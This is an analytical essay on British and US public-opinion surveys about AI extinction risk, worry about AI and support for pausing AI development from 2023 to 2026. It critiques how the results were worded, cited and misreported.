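The polls and the message test brought up AI before respondents gave an opinion. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked an open question without bringing up AI first. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The language model GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers into categories, a person checked them, and Elsey and Moss weighted the results to the adult population.

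They estimated that 9% would name AI, about the same as natural disasters. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked a similar open question earlier, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI.

YouGov had found a higher figure in Britain when it supplied a list. In its *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), 17% chose robots or AI among up to three likely causes of extinction, compared with 7% in February 2022. The difference between that 17% and the 9% a year later doesn't show that concern fell, because a list reminds people of causes they wouldn't have thought of. It also shows them that AI is an acceptable answer, which matters if people keep quiet about it for fear of looking silly. Elsey and Moss raised both possibilities but couldn't tell them apart.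 YouGov also asked its question shortly after the CAIS statement made headlines, which may have added to the 17%.

Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three causes, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. More answers per person should raise every cause's percentage, and climate change did score much higher in the open format than the 38% it got from YouGov's list. AI scored lower in the open format despite this advantage. Very roughly, it made up 3% of the answers people wrote themselves and 8 or 9% of those picked from the list, so the raw percentages understate how much the list raised AI's share.

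A limit of three answers can also create misleading differences between groups. Voters for the right-wing party Reform UK were the most likely to name AI, which surprised Elsey and Moss. They suggested that these voters may have had an answer to spare because fewer of them had chosen climate change.

Neither format measures how likely people think extinction is. Someone who writes "AI" in the third space may think the chance of extinction is one in a million. In YouGov's tracking, the share who picked AI rose by ten points in 15 months, but people did not become more likely to expect human extinction in their lifetime.

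## 2023 to 2026: how the results were used and what later surveys found

On 28 September 2023, Rethink Priorities published a press release, *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, summarizing the April poll, the June poll and the study of people who rejected the CAIS statement. It includes several results that an advocate might have left out, such as the low level of daily worry, AI's low rank among causes of human extinction, and the most common estimate of the risk that AI will cause extinction, about 1%.

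The headline is less careful because it goes on to describe Americans as "believing that AI risk mitigation is a global priority", as if that were why they support regulation. But the question about regulation was in the April poll and the CAIS statement was in the June one, so the results don't show how many people hold both views. The release also omits Elsey and Moss's warning about pseudo-opinions.

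### Who cited the polls

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, put two of the results on its website. A 2024 preview copy of its page *Polls & surveys on AI governance, safety and risks* lists 50% of Americans as supporting a pause and 25% as opposing one. The correct figure for support is 51%. The page also gives the full CAIS result, including the respondents who disagreed or were neutral.

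The current PauseAI page still lists the CAIS result but no longer lists the pause result, which was the lowest pause figure on the page. It does list a higher figure from the Sentience Institute, a research non-profit, which found 69.1% support for a six-month pause.

Neither version mentions how little people worried about AI or how few ranked it as the top threat. The page does include a higher figure for worry, from a British poll in which about half the public was at least somewhat worried about extinction from AI.

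Academic reviewers took more interest in the result that PauseAI left out, on daily worry about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for GovAI, calls the question a useful way to measure anxiety about AI and adds that too few studies look at how concern affects people day to day. The review also cites the 70% support for an FDA-like agency, and its description shows that this figure includes people who only leaned towards yes. It lists the figure right after Monmouth's 55% without discussing the difference.

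Other prominent documents rely on different polls. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from a consumer advocacy group, cites Gallup, Pew, the Future of Life Institute and many others, but not Rethink Priorities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* doesn't list Rethink Priorities' polls among the main surveys behind its chapter on public opinion. Senator Bernie Sanders, in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, used a Quinnipiac poll to argue that Congress must act. Nothing in these documents connects Elsey and Moss's polls to a law or an official's decision. Writers had many newer polls to choose from by 2026, so these omissions don't imply that the earlier polls were poor.

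### Mistakes in retelling the results

In the press release, Rethink Priorities wrote that 7.9% of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement thought AI was not yet a threat. The correct figure is 21.6%, or about 74 of the 342 people. The 7.9% is the share who mentioned both that theme and other priorities. The mix-up may have come from the original write-up, where Moss and Sleegers introduce the "not yet" theme without its percentage and give the 7.9% in the next sentence. The press release figure is almost two-thirds too low, and it concerns the objection that progress in AI was most likely to weaken.

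A second mistake came from a reader who recommended the study to other members of the Effective Altruism Forum and was surprised that "only 23%" of people doubted that AI could cause extinction. Moss replied that the 23% was a share of those who disagreed with the statement, not of everyone. Another reader took a Monmouth poll to mean that 55% of Americans considered AI an existential threat. Moss pointed out that Monmouth had asked about worry, not belief.

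All three mistakes made the public look more convinced of the danger than the surveys showed. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but readers who already take the risk seriously may be slower to question a figure that supports their view.

### Worry about AI in Pulse

Rethink Priorities repeated its question about daily worry about AI in Pulse, which also covers charitable giving and other causes. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) covers 4,890 adults surveyed between July and September 2024. *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) covers about 5,600 adults surveyed between February and April 2025.

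| Worry about AI in daily life | April 2023 | July–Sept 2024 | Feb–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 27% | 19% | 19% |
| Only a little bit | 44% | 41% | 37% |
| A fair amount | 21% | 27% | 29% |
| A lot or nearly all the time | 8% | 14% | 15% |

Most adults still worried little or not at all in 2025, but the share who worried at least a fair amount had grown from 29% to 44% in two years. Most of the increase came before the first wave of Pulse in 2024. Compared with April 2023, the Probability of Superiority was 58% for 2024 and 59% for 2025. Compared with June 2023, it was 56% for 2024 and 57% for 2025. Between the two Pulse waves it was only 51%, with an interval from 50% to 52%.

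Elsey and Moss interpret the 2025 figures as meaning that 57–59% of adults would report more worry than they would have in 2023. Their calculation is sound, but this interpretation is wrong. The measure pairs people surveyed in 2025 with different people surveyed in 2023, so it can't show how many individuals became more worried. The percentages in the table imply that the person from 2025 worries more in about 44% of pairs, the two worry equally in 29%, and the person from 2025 worries less in 27%. Adding half of the ties to the 44% gives the published 59%.

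The question covers every harm from AI, so the increase doesn't show that more people fear extinction either. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. YouGov's figure in April 2023 was 46%. If the wording and method were the same, concern about extinction fell while general worry rose.

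The 2025 report contradicts itself on race. The summary lists white adults among the groups that worried more, but the main text reports more worry among non-white respondents. The main text is probably right, because it discusses why Asian Americans' greater worry is surprising. Until Rethink Priorities corrects one of the two passages, it would be safer to cite neither.

Elsey and Moss thought that worry about AI might be levelling off and planned to check this in a third wave later in 2025, but the published AI results appear to stop at the second. Moss said in 2024 that the team originally wanted to run Pulse every month, to see how people reacted to events such as new models, but had to plan for every quarter instead because funding was limited.

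### Why the danger statement doesn't measure support for a pause

Pulse also asked people how far they agreed with several statements about AI. In 2025 the scale ran from −3 to +3. The highest average, 1.4, was for concern about ethical problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. A statement about danger to humanity averaged 1.2, and one that put ethical problems ahead of more speculative harms averaged 1.0. Support for speeding up AI development averaged −0.3. The results had barely changed since 2024.

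The danger statement is the closest of these to the 2023 question about a pause, but agreeing with it means accepting both that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity and that this makes research, regulation or pauses necessary. Someone who wants more research but opposes every kind of pause can agree with it, while someone who wants a pause to protect jobs may disagree if they doubt that humanity is in danger.

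An average also doesn't show how many respondents were supporters and how many were opponents. It could be 1.2 if everyone answered close to +1, or if 70% answered +3 and 30% answered −3. Pulse therefore can't be used to update the 51% from April 2023.

The statements are more informative about how people's concerns fit together. In 2024, people who agreed with the danger statement also tended to agree that ethical problems should come before speculative harms (a correlation of 0.49), even though the two views seem to compete. A habit of agreeing with everything can't fully explain this, because the same people tended to reject acceleration (−0.34). Elsey and Moss concluded that most people don't share the rivalry between advocates focused on catastrophe and those focused on ethics. The 2025 wave supports this conclusion. Agreement with the ethics statement was higher in a random group that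 saw it without the comparison to speculative harms than in one that saw it with the comparison.

### Polls on a pause in 2025 and 2026

Several other organizations have asked directly about a pause, and most have an interest in the answer. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. According to the institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollsters reached people by text message and through an online panel. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and rated arguments for and against developing each.

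In its survey for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, the polling company Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a pause, but it did not mention any critics. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and the news site Common Dreams reported the results. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

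The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, used a different method in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). It had 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels choose between pairs of policies. One was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is effectively a pause.

| Poll | What people judged | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsey and Moss, April 2023 | Pause on some kinds of AI development | 51% | 25% |
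| Verasight, July–Aug 2025 | Pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% | 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, Sept–Oct 2025 | Immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
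| Data for Progress, Sept 2026 | Pause plus permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |

Most of the later figures are higher than 51%, and support may well have grown, but none of the later polls repeated Elsey and Moss's wording. They asked about more powerful AI or attached a condition such as proof of safety. The Data for Progress result also combines a pause with a permanent ban, so it has the same flaw as the Pulse danger statement. The closest evidence of a trend comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise awareness of existential risks. According to PauseAI, the group found that US support for a government-mandated pause had risen from 56% to 66%.

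The AI Policy Institute's two results matter more for interpreting the 2023 poll. The ban won easily against no regulation and lost badly to safety standards, a difference of 42 points. The wording made the standards more attractive by promising that they would prevent bioweapons and stop AI from escaping human control, so voters could have the main benefit of a ban without giving up more powerful AI. Still, the institute found a similar effect with local data centers, where support for an identically worded ban fell from 57% to 38% once the alternative included safeguards. Elsey and Moss asked people to judge a pause by itself, so many of the 51% who supported it might have preferred their FDA-like agency if forced to choose.

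The AI Policy Institute has its own stake in this finding. In its *New Polling*, from January 2026, an official of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, calls for AI legislation. But we can compare the institute's sample with a better one on one question. In June 2026 the institute found that 56% of likely voters were more concerned than excited about AI. That month the Pew Research Center found 52% among 3,488 members of its own panel, up from 37% in 2021. The answer options differed, so this is a rough check, but it doesn't suggest that the institute's sample was unusually hostile to AI.

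The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better designed to track opinion over time. The center asked a probability-based panel the same core questions in February–March and June–July 2026, surveying about 1,300 adults each time.

### A mandate or an answer to an unfamiliar question

The Future of Life Institute wrote that its poll, in which 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, "signals a clear mandate" for caution. Supporters of this view can cite other polls that found majorities for oversight. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, oversight had between 59% and 78% support under all eight wordings, and majorities in both parties. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% favored strict regulation and 25% favored minimal regulation in an August 2026 survey. In a 2025 Gallup poll cited by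 Public Citizen, 80% wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly as a result.

A mandate for a pause in particular is harder to find. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 64% supported an immediate pause and 73% supported slow development, so at least 37% supported both. A person could want one and then the other, but the poll doesn't show which these respondents would choose if they could have only one.

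Unfamiliarity with the topic is another problem. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that AI isn't at the front of most people's minds. Pew therefore words its questions carefully and often offers "not sure", which up to about a fifth of people choose. Dreksler and colleagues add that surveys seldom explain the trade-offs between policies or ask people to weigh AI against other political issues. In Jain's June 2026 poll for the magazine The Argument, which did cover priorities, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

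In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the people who scored highest on knowledge of AI were the most worried. Among them, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But part of this gap comes from the scoring. Respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so anyone who already thought AI was dangerous would tend to score higher. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open than most to unrestricted development, which 46% of them supported.

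Support for mandatory safety tests is broad, so a politician who backs them probably risks little public anger. But the issue has low salience, so backing them may not gain many votes, and doing nothing may not lose many.

Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) describes likely Democratic presidential contenders avoiding the idea of a pause that August. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on data centers and declined to comment on halting AI itself. Representative Ro Khanna supported a pause on data center construction in three states. Candidates may be silent because of donors or doubts about the policy, but both representatives backed pauses on data centers, which voters can see being built near their homes.
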